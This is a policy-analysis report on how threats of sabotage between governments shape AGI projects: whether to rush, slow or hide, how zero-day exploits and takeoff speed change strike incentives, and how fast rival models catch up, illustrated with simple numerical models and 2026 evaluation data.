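When one government's project is easier to stop than the other's, the risk of being stopped again restrains mainly that government. If each government gets an attempt after the other fails, one whose rivals could stop 90 per cent of its attempts would hold back until AGI was worth 125, while one whose rivals could stop only 10 per cent would go ahead at about 14. Both governments would therefore want to make their own projects harder to stop.

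The formula treats π as fixed, but a government that hurried to deploy before saboteurs could act would have less time for safety research.

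## What a threatened project does

A government whose AI project is threatened with sabotage could rush it, slow it down, hide it or give it up. The best choice depends largely on what would make the saboteurs act. Nuclear planners faced a simpler version of this problem with missiles.

### From missiles to models

A ballistic missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. If its target is a missile silo, the silo's owner must fire within that half-hour or risk losing the weapon. This is the original use-it-or-lose-it pressure. One response was launch on warning, which means firing when radars and satellites report an attack, before any warhead lands. An enemy who expects this gains less from surprise, because the silos may be empty when the warheads arrive. But leaders then have only minutes to decide, and they have to trust their sensors. In November 1979,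 American warning computers displayed a large Soviet attack because exercise data had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles.

Submarines eased this pressure, but *Against racing to AGI* warns that AI able to find submarines could push nuclear powers back towards hair-trigger alert.

An AI project under threat is usually unfinished, so rushing it lowers the quality of the result, whereas a missile in a silo is finished and works equally well throughout a crisis. The project's owner also has longer to decide than a missile's owner, since a threat of sabotage may last for years. If the project's owner has kept copies of the model elsewhere, a strike would mainly reduce its computing power.

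Unlike firing a missile, which invites retaliation, deploying a powerful AI might remove the danger altogether. Mazarr argues that a side which reached superintelligence before its rival struck could block the strike, and with it the rival's whole strategy. A government that believed this would be most eager to hurry in the last months before completion, when its rival would also be most tempted to attack.

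### Six responses

Stopping makes sense if sabotage is almost certain to succeed and the rival will stop too. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt superintelligence development, adds that cautious leaders might stop even when the average payoff favours going on, for fear of losing a huge investment or setting off an escalation. But the essay also suggests that fear of a rival's superintelligence could lead them to take risks they would normally refuse.

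A visible slowdown lets the project continue. It appeals to a government whose rival can see the change and will respond to it. For example, a company might postpone letting its models run research by themselves and allow foreign inspectors to confirm the delay. Without such proof, the project would lose time without becoming any safer.

Hurrying is more attractive when each month of work adds to the danger, whatever the owner does. Iraq is a rough precedent. Soon after invading Kuwait in August 1990, with war likely, it began a crash programme to make a single bomb from reactor fuel that international inspectors were monitoring. It hoped to finish within months, but the bombing that began in January 1991 ended the attempt.

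After the Osirak raid, Iraq built up a larger, hidden programme to enrich uranium, and inspectors learned its extent only after the 1991 war. An AI developer could hide its buildings and also understate its progress. In AI Frontiers, Arnold suggests that China might spread false information to seem less advanced than it is, and that this would be rational for a state trying to avoid sabotage. Secrecy becomes easier if developers can do the work with fewer chips or spread it across many ordinary datacentres.

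Early deployment is tempting if an unfinished model is already good enough to protect the project, perhaps by finding intruders in the datacentre's networks. But deploying it also shows the rival what the model can do, which may be enough to convince the rival to strike.

A government can also strike the forces that threaten its project, provided it can find them. A fixed missile base is easier to find than hackers, who can work through rented servers in a third country. Arnold describes how a government might reason: the rival will attack if it thinks we are close to superintelligence, an attack would mean defeat, so we must attack first. This is Schelling's burglar problem again. The pressure to strike first is greatest on a government that is close to finishing and knows its rival has noticed.

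Karl Mueller, in the essays collected by Perry World House and RAND, sorts ways of averting attacks on AGI projects into protection, threats of retaliation and reassurance. He thinks threats of retaliation are hard to make credible against limited or deniable attacks, the kind MAIM's supporters expect first. A government that keeps its project secret is using a form of protection, and one that visibly slows down is offering reassurance. A government that speeds up is instead betting that an attack will come too late to stop the project.

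### A model of rushing

The following model is this report's own, and its numbers are invented. A government decides in advance to work for *T* months and then deploy. In the meantime it faces a constant monthly hazard, *h*, that saboteurs will end the project. A hazard of 0.02 means about a 2 per cent chance of being stopped each month, and a hazard of 0.3 about a 26 per cent chance. The chance of lasting *T* months is e<sup>−hT</sup>. The chance that the finished AGI is safe is 1 − e<sup>−λT</sup>, the curve from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, in which λ is the rate at which safety research pays off. The chance of ending up with safe AGI is therefore

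e<sup>−hT</sup>(1 − e<sup>−λT</sup>)

Each extra month makes the AGI more likely to be safe but the project less likely to survive. The chance of success is highest when

*T* = ln(1 + λ/*h*) / λ

With λ at 0.1 a month, the model gives these rounded results:

| Monthly hazard (*h*) | Best time to deploy | Chance of finishing | Chance that a finished AGI is safe | Chance of safe AGI | Chance of unsafe AGI |
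|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 18 months | 70 per cent | 83 per cent | 58 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 0.1 | 7 months | 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 25 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 0.3 | 3 months | 42 per cent | 25 per cent | 11 per cent | 32 per cent |

The saboteurs in the last row are far more dangerous to the project than those in the first, yet the chance of an unsafe AGI is nearly three times as high. If the government had kept to its 18-month plan, these saboteurs would have stopped the project more than 99 per cent of the time. Because the government deploys after three months instead, it often deploys an AGI before they can stop the project, and that AGI is probably unsafe.

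A strong enough threat would stop the government from starting. If safe AGI is worth 100 and the attempt costs 20, the project is worth an average of 38 in the first row, 5 in the second and about −9 in the third. The government would not start if the hazard were above about 0.14. Just below that point, it would still go ahead and, after five and a half months, deploy an AGI with only a 42 per cent chance of being safe. Strengthening the threat therefore makes the world less safe until the threat is strong enough to prevent the attempt.

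The rival may not know how high the hazard must be before the government gives up. If the government values safe AGI at 1,000 instead of 100, it will not give up until the hazard reaches about 1.8, or roughly an 83 per cent chance of being stopped each month. That figure is too high because the model lets a project be as short as its owner likes. If training alone took six months, a hazard that high would make the attempt hopeless.

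The table also assumes that an unsafe AGI is no worse for the government than being stopped. If a disaster would instead mean a loss of 100, the best time to deploy is about seven months later at every level of hazard, so the three projects would take roughly 25, 14 and 10 months. The government would also give up at a lower hazard, about 0.07. Fear of disaster therefore makes the government rush less, though more sabotage still shortens the project. This fear slows a government less if it expects its rival to cause the same disaster anyway, as in Tan's suicide region.

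### When the danger depends on progress

The analysis so far assumes that the risk of sabotage is the same whatever the project does. Hendrycks and Khoja want to tie threats of sabotage to the riskiest kinds of work, such as an intelligence recursion. If that worked, the project's best response could be to slow down.

Suppose the hazard is proportional to the project's pace. An 18-month project with a hazard of 0.02 a month has a 70 per cent chance of finishing. If the government halves the time to nine months, the hazard doubles to 0.04 and the chance of finishing stays at 70 per cent, so the government sacrifices safety without protecting the project any better. If the hazard instead rises with the square of the pace, it reaches 0.08 for the nine-month project, and the chance of finishing falls to 49 per cent. In either case the government should slow down as far as its other concerns allow,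 including the risk that a rival will finish first.

Saboteurs can only respond to progress they can see, so a threatened project also has an incentive to hide. In the model, the best achievable chance of success depends only on the ratio of *h* to λ. Hiding therefore raises that chance if it reduces the hazard by a larger proportion than it slows safety research. Suppose a project faces a hazard of 0.1 in the open. Moving it to an isolated site might cut the hazard to 0.02 but halve λ to 0.05, because fewer researchers and chips would be available. The government would then work for 25 months instead of seven, and its chance of obtaining safe AGI would rise from 25 to 43 per cent.

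A hidden project may therefore be more careful than an exposed one, even though its secrecy casts suspicion on other sites. Arnold adds that a campaign to understate progress would be especially destabilising if the other side detected it.

If rivals draw a sharp red line and leave a project alone until its AI begins to do research without human help, the government can do its safety work first and then develop the rest as fast as possible. With 12 months of safety work and a two-month final push at a hazard of 0.3, it would have a 41 per cent chance of success, compared with 11 per cent if it faced that hazard from the start. MIRI thinks the gap between acceptable uses of AI and a decisive advantage could be extremely short, which would leave rivals little time to react.

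This calculation assumes that early safety work still applies to the finished system. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum) discusses an argument that progress in safety research depends on more capable systems to study. If that is right, much of the work can begin only after the project crosses the line, when its developers have the most reason to hurry.

### Whether deterrence slows both sides

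Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to bring "reciprocal slow down", because neither government would press ahead with a project that it expected its rival to wreck. They therefore reject the view that mutual threats speed up a race. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also suggests that the threat of sabotage might be enough to keep progress slow without actual attacks. For this to work, AGI projects would have to keep out terrorists and other non-state groups while remaining vulnerable to rival states' spies and saboteurs.

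The disagreement with the rushing argument is mostly about whether saboteurs respond to visible progress. If they do, a government that slows down becomes safer, and its rival has less to fear and can slow down too, reversing Schelling's spiral. If sabotage is equally likely each month whatever the project does, slowing down only prolongs the exposure. Real saboteurs would probably fall between these cases. Their governments would want to respond to progress but would often be guessing about it, and their hackers might strike whenever they happened to gain access.

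Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that both governments must also already believe in the threat. A government that learns of it late, when its project is nearly finished, may prefer rushing to finish over halting, especially if superintelligence could block a strike.

MIRI's essay offers some evidence, which it acknowledges is limited, from two tabletop exercises in which players acted out an AI crisis. The United States and China commonly used covert sabotage against each other's projects, and both projects continued at a reduced speed. Supporters of deterrence hope for restraint, but in these exercises the projects slowed because of damage. A laboratory that loses three months to sabotage may try to recover them by testing its models less.

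The exercises also suggest that the model overstates the pressure to rush by assuming that a successful attack ends the project. According to MIRI, even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. A government that expects sabotage to delay its project by some months has less reason to deploy an unfinished system, and less reason to stop, than one that expects to lose everything.

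Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could slow AI only for a time, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers make progress without huge datacentres. They consider threats of missile attack dangerously unstable, but rivals would have no other threat left if projects became well protected against hackers. They still think deterrence deserves study, because an open race also risks nuclear escalation, and they do not claim to know which risk is greater. Frelinger and Mueller favour backups and spare capacity, which would reduce the urge to rush and would not rely on threats.

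### Weapons that expire

Saboteurs can face use-it-or-lose-it pressure too. Many cyberattacks depend on a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers do not know about. Once they find and fix it, the attack no longer works on updated systems. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* notes that an attacker may want to use a zero-day early, for fear that someone else will use it first and expose it.

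A government that holds a zero-day also has a reason to wait before using it. According to *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026), attackers save zero-days for high-value targets because the flaws are so valuable. A rival's AI project on the verge of success would be such a target. Suppose a flaw is worth 30 to a government that uses it today and 100 if it still works a year from now, when the rival's project will be close to completion. If the flaw has a 5 per cent chance each month of being found and fixed, it has a 54 per cent chance of lasting the year, so the government does better to wait. At 15 per cent a month, the chance of its lasting the year falls to 14 per cent, and the government does better to use it now. The two choices have equal expected value when the monthly chance is just under 10 per cent.

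AI could strengthen or weaken the incentive to use zero-days early. *Implementing Data Diodes* also reports that AI is speeding up their discovery. If defenders use it to find and fix their own flaws, the flaws an attacker holds will stop working sooner, which favours early use. If attackers can use it to replace lost flaws easily, they will have less reason to act before a particular one is fixed. A government that holds a good stock of flaws today but expects to find few new ones would face the most pressure to act early.

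*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) measures how quickly attackers move, using public data on 3,549 pairs, each matching a software flaw with attacks that exploited it. For the median exploited flaw in 2025, attacks had begun by the day the flaw became public. The share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of disclosure has roughly tripled since 2018. The median delay is exactly zero days partly because of rounding to whole days, but the paper reports that the overall trend is robust. These figures cover the period around disclosure, so they do not show how long a government can keep a flaw secret beforehand. The choice between using a flaw and saving it depends on that length of time.

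*Cyber C2* (2024) notes that some exploits stay usable longer than others. Operators of industrial equipment often avoid taking it offline for updates, so a flaw in a power plant's controls may last longer than one in a laboratory's office network. A government that planned to disable a datacentre's power supply might therefore feel less hurried than one that planned to corrupt a training run.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the secrecy around AGI projects, and the possibly irreversible advantage of deploying AGI weapons first, create a "digital first-strike" incentive. It also warns that rivals may act on rumours of a breakthrough. The argument is weaker for weapons that consist mainly of knowledge about software flaws, because their effects are often temporary. The owner of such a weapon has a reason to act quickly, but the gain may be too small to justify a war.

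Fearon points out in the Perry World House collection that an AGI much better at attacking computer systems should also be much better at finding and closing the holes in its owner's defences. A saboteur who expects a rival's next model to close those holes has reason to act before the model is ready. The builders can foresee that, which gives them a reason to finish it sooner.

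## How uncertain timelines and fast takeoff change the incentives

A government deciding whether to sabotage a rival's AI project has to guess how much time it has left. This depends on when someone will first build a system powerful enough to give a decisive advantage, how fast the last stretch of development will go, and how far along the rival already is. People often call all three "timelines", but a government can be confident about one without knowing the others.

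### Date, speed and position

In the strike condition, *q* is the chance that the rival gains a decisive advantage. Over a fixed period, such as the next two years, it is roughly the product of three probabilities: that a decisive system arrives in that period, that the rival builds it first, and that development then moves fast enough for the rival to keep its lead. If a government puts these at 40, 50 and 60 per cent, *q* is 12 per cent. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that sabotage would bring the government a loss of 20 but avert 80 per cent of the expected loss from waiting, including the 6 added by its fear of being attacked. It would then sabotage the rival only if *q* exceeded 19 per cent, so it waits.

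Bad news about the timeline, the rival's chance of finishing first or the speed of takeoff could be enough on its own to change the government's mind. *q* would rise to 24 per cent if the government came to believe that a decisive system was 80 per cent likely within two years. It would rise to 22 per cent if spies reported that the rival was 90 per cent likely to finish first, and to 20 per cent if a fast takeoff became certain. Only bad news about all three would raise *q* above the 44 per cent required for an open attack costing 40.

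A government can learn from its own laboratories when advanced AI is likely to arrive, but it depends on spies and the rival's disclosures to judge how close the rival is. Nobody can observe the speed of takeoff until it begins.

### Whether there is time to act

Suppose a government needs *k* months to confirm its intelligence, decide and carry out a strike, and the rival's advantage becomes irreversible *G* months after the danger becomes recognisable. The government can strike on clear evidence only if *k* is less than *G*.

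Suppose the government cannot tell whether its rival is close to success (*q* = 60 per cent) or far from it (*q* = 5 per cent), and thinks the two equally likely. Its expected loss is 27.7 if it sabotages the project now and 38.5 if it never does. If it could wait until it knew how close the rival was, and sabotage the project only if the rival was close, its expected loss would be 22.1. Waiting is therefore best if *k* is less than *G*. Otherwise the government will find out too late to act, and it does better to sabotage the project now, even though there is an even chance that the rival is far from success.

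In a fast takeoff, *G* might be two months. Suppose the government needs five months to act, with one to confirm the intelligence, one to decide and three to prepare. It would have to start three months before the signs were clear, and at that point it might put *q* at only 25 per cent. Sabotage costing 20 would avert a loss of 24.8, so the government would go ahead, despite a 75 per cent chance that the rival would not have gained a decisive advantage anyway. An open attack costing 40 would not be worthwhile until clear signs raised *q* to 60 per cent, and by then the government would have too little time to carry it out.

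The government could shorten *k* by planting malicious code in the rival's power plants in advance and authorising commanders to use it. But a rival that found the code would have good reason to expect an attack. The builder can also compare *k* and *G*. If extra chips would cut its last stretch from eight months to four, a sprint would let it finish before a government that needs five months could act.

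A slow takeoff gives the government plenty of time, but no single increase in risk is large enough to justify an attack. Suppose *q* starts at 5 per cent and rises by three points every quarter for four years. Each step adds only 3 to the government's expected loss, and an open attack would avert only 2.4 of that. The accumulated risk first justifies an attack that carries a loss of 40 after the fourteenth step, when *q* reaches 47 per cent. That step looks just like the thirteenth, so the government would struggle to explain to its allies why it had gone to war. This is the gradual approach that Wildeford and Delaney thought would defeat MAIM.

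The attack may never become worthwhile. The rival could spend those four years copying its models and protecting its sites. If that reduced the share of the danger a strike averts by two points a quarter, an attack at the end would avert a loss of only 28. A slow takeoff therefore makes war less likely, but it also makes the threat of a strike less useful for stopping a patient rival.

*G* also depends on how quickly foreign officials accept what is happening. The Modern War Institute compares superintelligence with the first Soviet nuclear test, which British and American weather aircraft detected by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe the American nuclear monopoly had ended until they saw more evidence. Superintelligence would probably leave no such physical trace, and people might recognise it only gradually. If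 a takeoff lasted a year and analysts took nine months to agree that it had begun, *G* would be three months.

### Kreps and Brundage on speed

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks a long approach to AGI is more dangerous than a short one. In her chapter of the Perry World House collection, she argues that states are most likely to miscalculate in a "pre-AGI zone", where each is unsure of the other's capabilities, intentions and red lines. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If AGI came sooner and rivals could see it coming, they would spend less time guessing about each other.

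Kreps also hopes that AGI would help governments foresee how a rival might interpret a blockade or sanctions. She imagines states and companies running separate simulations with shared methods so that their forecasts converge. But this help would arrive only with AGI, too late to reduce tensions while it is being developed.

Her argument rests on two assumptions. She expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, so "faster" still leaves governments time to adjust. She also assumes moderate transparency, in which rivals can see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, but not the designs or data behind them. She accepts that a state would be at a disadvantage if it disclosed its work while its rival kept its own hidden, and that China might prefer secrecy.

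A shorter approach can be safer because it leaves fewer years in which a mistaken strike could happen. If unclear conditions create a 2 per cent chance of such a strike each year, the risk is about 33 per cent over 20 years but just under 10 per cent over five. The five-year approach would be as dangerous as the 20-year one only if haste raised the yearly risk to about 8 per cent.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, gives reasons in the same collection to think that haste could raise it that much. He argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners. Outside testers now get days or weeks with a new model, while two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. He adds that Cold War stability took years of diplomacy and strategic thinking, while AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. A state that believed its rival was about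 to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel overwhelming pressure to strike, even on incomplete information.

Kreps and Brundage are partly discussing different periods. Kreps wants to shorten the years of uncertainty before anyone is close to AGI, while Brundage fears that events near the end will move too fast for the people who have to respond. A government could accept both arguments and want progress towards AGI to be quick and visible at first, then slow in the last stretch. But AI that speeds up research would tend to shorten both periods.

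### What a rival can observe

The transparency Kreps discusses is hard to achieve, as Jason Ross Arnold explains in AI Frontiers. Supporters of MAIM want governments to monitor mainly computing power, chips and datacentres. Arnold thinks new algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data matter as much and are much harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had built for considerably less than leading American models cost. The release surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

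A government that watches the wrong signs can raise a false alarm or miss a powerful new model design. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, an American agency sees China stockpiling advanced chips and infers a bid for superintelligence, when China is only preparing a national cloud-computing service. More spying might reduce both errors, but the target cannot easily tell whether a spy is monitoring its progress or stealing its methods. Monitoring is also harder because at least a dozen laboratories in the United States are developing advanced models.

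False alarms matter most when real bids are rare. Suppose that one in 20 large build-ups of chips is a bid for a decisive advantage, and that an intelligence service raises the alarm for 80 per cent of real bids but also for 20 per cent of ordinary projects. After one alarm, the chance that a build-up is a real bid is only about 17 per cent. A second, independent alarm would raise it to 46 per cent. If every real bid succeeds, 17 per cent is just short of the 19 per cent needed for sabotage, while 46 per cent exceeds even the 44 per cent needed for an open attack.

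There may be no time for a second warning in a fast takeoff. A slow takeoff may produce several warnings, but they are not independent if they all come from counting chips.

The Modern War Institute suggests that uncertainty could also restrain governments. In its nuclear example, a state that cannot tell decoys from real submarines has less confidence in a first strike. The same could be true of AI if an attacker did not know which datacentre mattered, because a strike would probably avert less of the danger. Doubt about how advanced the project is does not discourage a strike in this way.

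### The pace in late 2026

The best-known measure of AI progress is the "time horizon" published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Time horizons have recently doubled about every four months.

This number is uncertain because it depends on the tasks and statistical methods METR uses. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for the much newer GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. This made the trend steeper, although the models had not changed. The best models also began to complete nearly all the tasks, and METR (2026) warned in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to the choice of statistical method. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent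 models' estimated horizons by up to 20 per cent.

Equal multiples of an AI's time horizon do not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a time horizon of three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

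*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update included much longer tasks and more tasks that require judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. This weakness matters for takeoff because an AI that ran its own research would have to choose what to study.

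METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published two weeks earlier, was more alarming. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but was very uncertain about that share. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

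In October, people still directed the work at Anthropic, so the company had not crossed Hendrycks and Khoja's red line of fully autonomous research. But according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November, gives a more modest picture. It estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents could complete alone rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Brundage's prediction that AI would be superhuman in almost all coding by the end of 2025 now looks too early. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked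 out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's.

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such company data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He finds that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied. His objection is strongest against predictions that extend a benchmark trend for years, and weaker against METR's finding about Anthropic, which has released much less data of this kind.

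### Whether progress feeds on itself

Faster research does not necessarily lead to a fast takeoff. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the question of how soon AI will automate AI research from whether progress will then keep accelerating. In his account, better models do more research work, which adds to the total research effort, which in turn produces better models. Progress accelerates only if this whole loop is strong enough to sustain it without more computing power.

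Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. The second link might still fail, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas, but METR's result counts against the strictest version of this view. Anthropic sped up even though its computing power was growing no faster than before. Davidson thinks the third link is slightly stronger than he had assumed. Overall, he thinks the loop "could go either way".

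Small differences in the loop's strength have large effects on *G*. Suppose AI has to double in capability five times to go from human-level research to a decisive advantage, the first doubling takes six months, and outsiders recognise the danger only after the third:

| Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for all five | Time for the last two (*G*) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent longer | 45 months | 23 months |
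| The same length | 30 months | 12 months |
| 30 per cent shorter | 17 months | 3.5 months |
| Half as long | 12 months | 1 month |

A government that needs five months to act could do so in the first two cases but not in the last two. Davidson adds that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even if progress did not keep accelerating. If each doubling took the same time, a twofold speedup would cut *G* from 12 months to six, and a threefold speedup would cut it to four.

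### The spread of forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has changed its estimates quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines and said that nobody knew what time horizon would correspond to the milestone.

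Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shortened their timelines much further after METR's study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This means a system that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that such a system would arrive before 2029.

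Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance for 2027 somewhat below half and argued that some people were overreacting. Adam Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, puts superintelligence three to five years away, but only if models keep improving predictably with scale, which he does not take for granted. Mother Jones found that even people who worry about extreme risks mostly expect them in a few years, not a few months. In 2025, Kreps estimated that AGI was 15 to 30 years away.

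These dates refer to different events. A superhuman AI researcher might mark the start of a takeoff, but it does not yet give its owner a decisive advantage over a nuclear power.

### Judging a rival on this evidence

Suppose one adviser tells a head of government that a decisive system is 70 per cent likely within two years, and another puts the chance at 10 per cent. If both see a 50 per cent chance that the rival gets there first and a 60 per cent chance that its lead then lasts, the first adviser's *q* is 21 per cent and the second's is 3 per cent. Only the first would find sabotage worthwhile, and then only just, while neither would support an open attack. The decision could therefore depend on which adviser the government consults, and officials who already favoured sabotage could choose the one whose forecast supports it.

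A foreign government also sees less than these forecasters do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers public models, but not all of them. Anthropic's speed-up is clear only when analysts include its unreleased models. Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who looked only at public models could have argued that the pace had barely changed apart from one jump. He also thought METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

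Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show others how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but it is a problem for Kreps's proposal, because the details that would let a rival judge the danger accurately might also help it catch up.

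Even full access may not settle whether a project has crossed a line. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have passed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. If a developer and its invited reviewers can disagree about this, a foreign intelligence service would be unwise to treat its own estimate as firm.

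The same evidence may also affect Beijing and Washington differently. For China's leaders, METR's study suggests both that powerful AI may come sooner and that an American company may build it first, and each raises their estimate of *q*. They might also dismiss the study as publicity, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had removed the evidence they would need to check it. For American leaders, the study suggests that powerful AI may come sooner but gives them little reason to think China is closer to winning. Washington could therefore see the study as a reason for confidence while Beijing began to wonder how long it could safely wait.

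## Whether short leads and rapid diffusion calm the race

A government's fear of a rival's AI project depends partly on how long the rival would be the only one with the result. If followers can reproduce a breakthrough within months, the winner has little time to exploit it and coming second is less harmful, so *w* in the strike condition falls. An attacker also achieves less by destroying one project if other developers have similar models or soon will, so *e* falls too.

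In the earlier example with a 60 per cent chance of a decisive advantage, the government went ahead with an open attack because it lost 40 by attacking but averted a loss of 52.8. If followers catch up quickly enough to cut *w* from 100 to 40, the attack averts a loss of only 24, so the government waits.

It might still use its hackers. Sabotage that brings a loss of 20 is worthwhile when it averts a loss of 24, and remains so unless *e* also falls from 80 per cent to below about 67. An untraceable hack that brings a loss of 5 is worthwhile until *e* falls below about 17 per cent. Short leads therefore discourage missile strikes more than they discourage covert sabotage.

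The calming argument depends on followers catching up before the winner can turn a better model into lasting power. If they do, *w* falls.

### How far behind the followers are

Most estimates compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, whose parameters (weights) anyone can download. The best closed models are American and the best open ones Chinese, so the lag between them is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries.

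The research organisation Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. Its *Open-weight models* lists estimates of three months in October 2025 and, for hacking skills alone, six to seven months in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag on hacking tests at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

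The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a wider gap. It estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind. On the tests DeepSeek reported, the model looked only about two months behind. Some of CAISI's tests were unpublished, so developers could not prepare for them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But Interconnects, an AI newsletter, points out that CAISI's result depends heavily on the choice of tests, and that both CAISI and Epoch run models in simple set-ups without the coding tools their developers trained them to use.

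Assessments of individual models vary just as much. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg Businessweek, describes Kimi K3, released in July by the Chinese company Moonshot, as practically equal to Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of hacking skills, placed it significantly below the newest leading models.

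Release dates also understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from an average lag of seven months and adds about two, because American companies often hold back their best models for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* also suggested a gap of up to nine months, as Washington blocked the rental of advanced chips in Asia.

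Four to nine months is a reasonable range for past lags, but AISI cautions that its figures do not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that two American models made in April. The argument that short leads calm the race depends on followers continuing to keep up when the leader has the most to hide.

### How capability spreads

ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. They benefit through several channels, each of which leaves something out:

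| Channel | What the follower gains | What the follower still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Ideas that others have shown to work | Unpublished methods |
| Open weights | A working model to copy and modify | The data and methods behind it |
| Distillation | Skills learned from a released model's answers | The abilities of unreleased models |
| Later purchases of training data | Similar material at a lower price | The months spent waiting |
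| Theft | Secret methods or a complete model | The team that can build its successor |
| Movement of staff | Know-how that nobody has written down | The former employer's computers |

ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals. That advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute thinks distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, cuts that lead by about half, though the evidence is scarce. Several leading Chinese developers deny relying on distillation.

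American companies now try to block distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences, which include hiding a model's full reasoning, have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk adds that customers can still see the code a model writes and check it by running it. Coding is also where Chinese models seem to have learned most from American ones, and it is the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

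Returning researchers bring less knowledge to China than a few famous cases suggest. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 of them still did.

Open weights mostly spread Chinese work to the rest of the world, so they do little to help China catch up. But they make Chinese models hard to destroy, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. An attack on Moonshot's computers could delay its next model, but Kimi K3 would still be running elsewhere.

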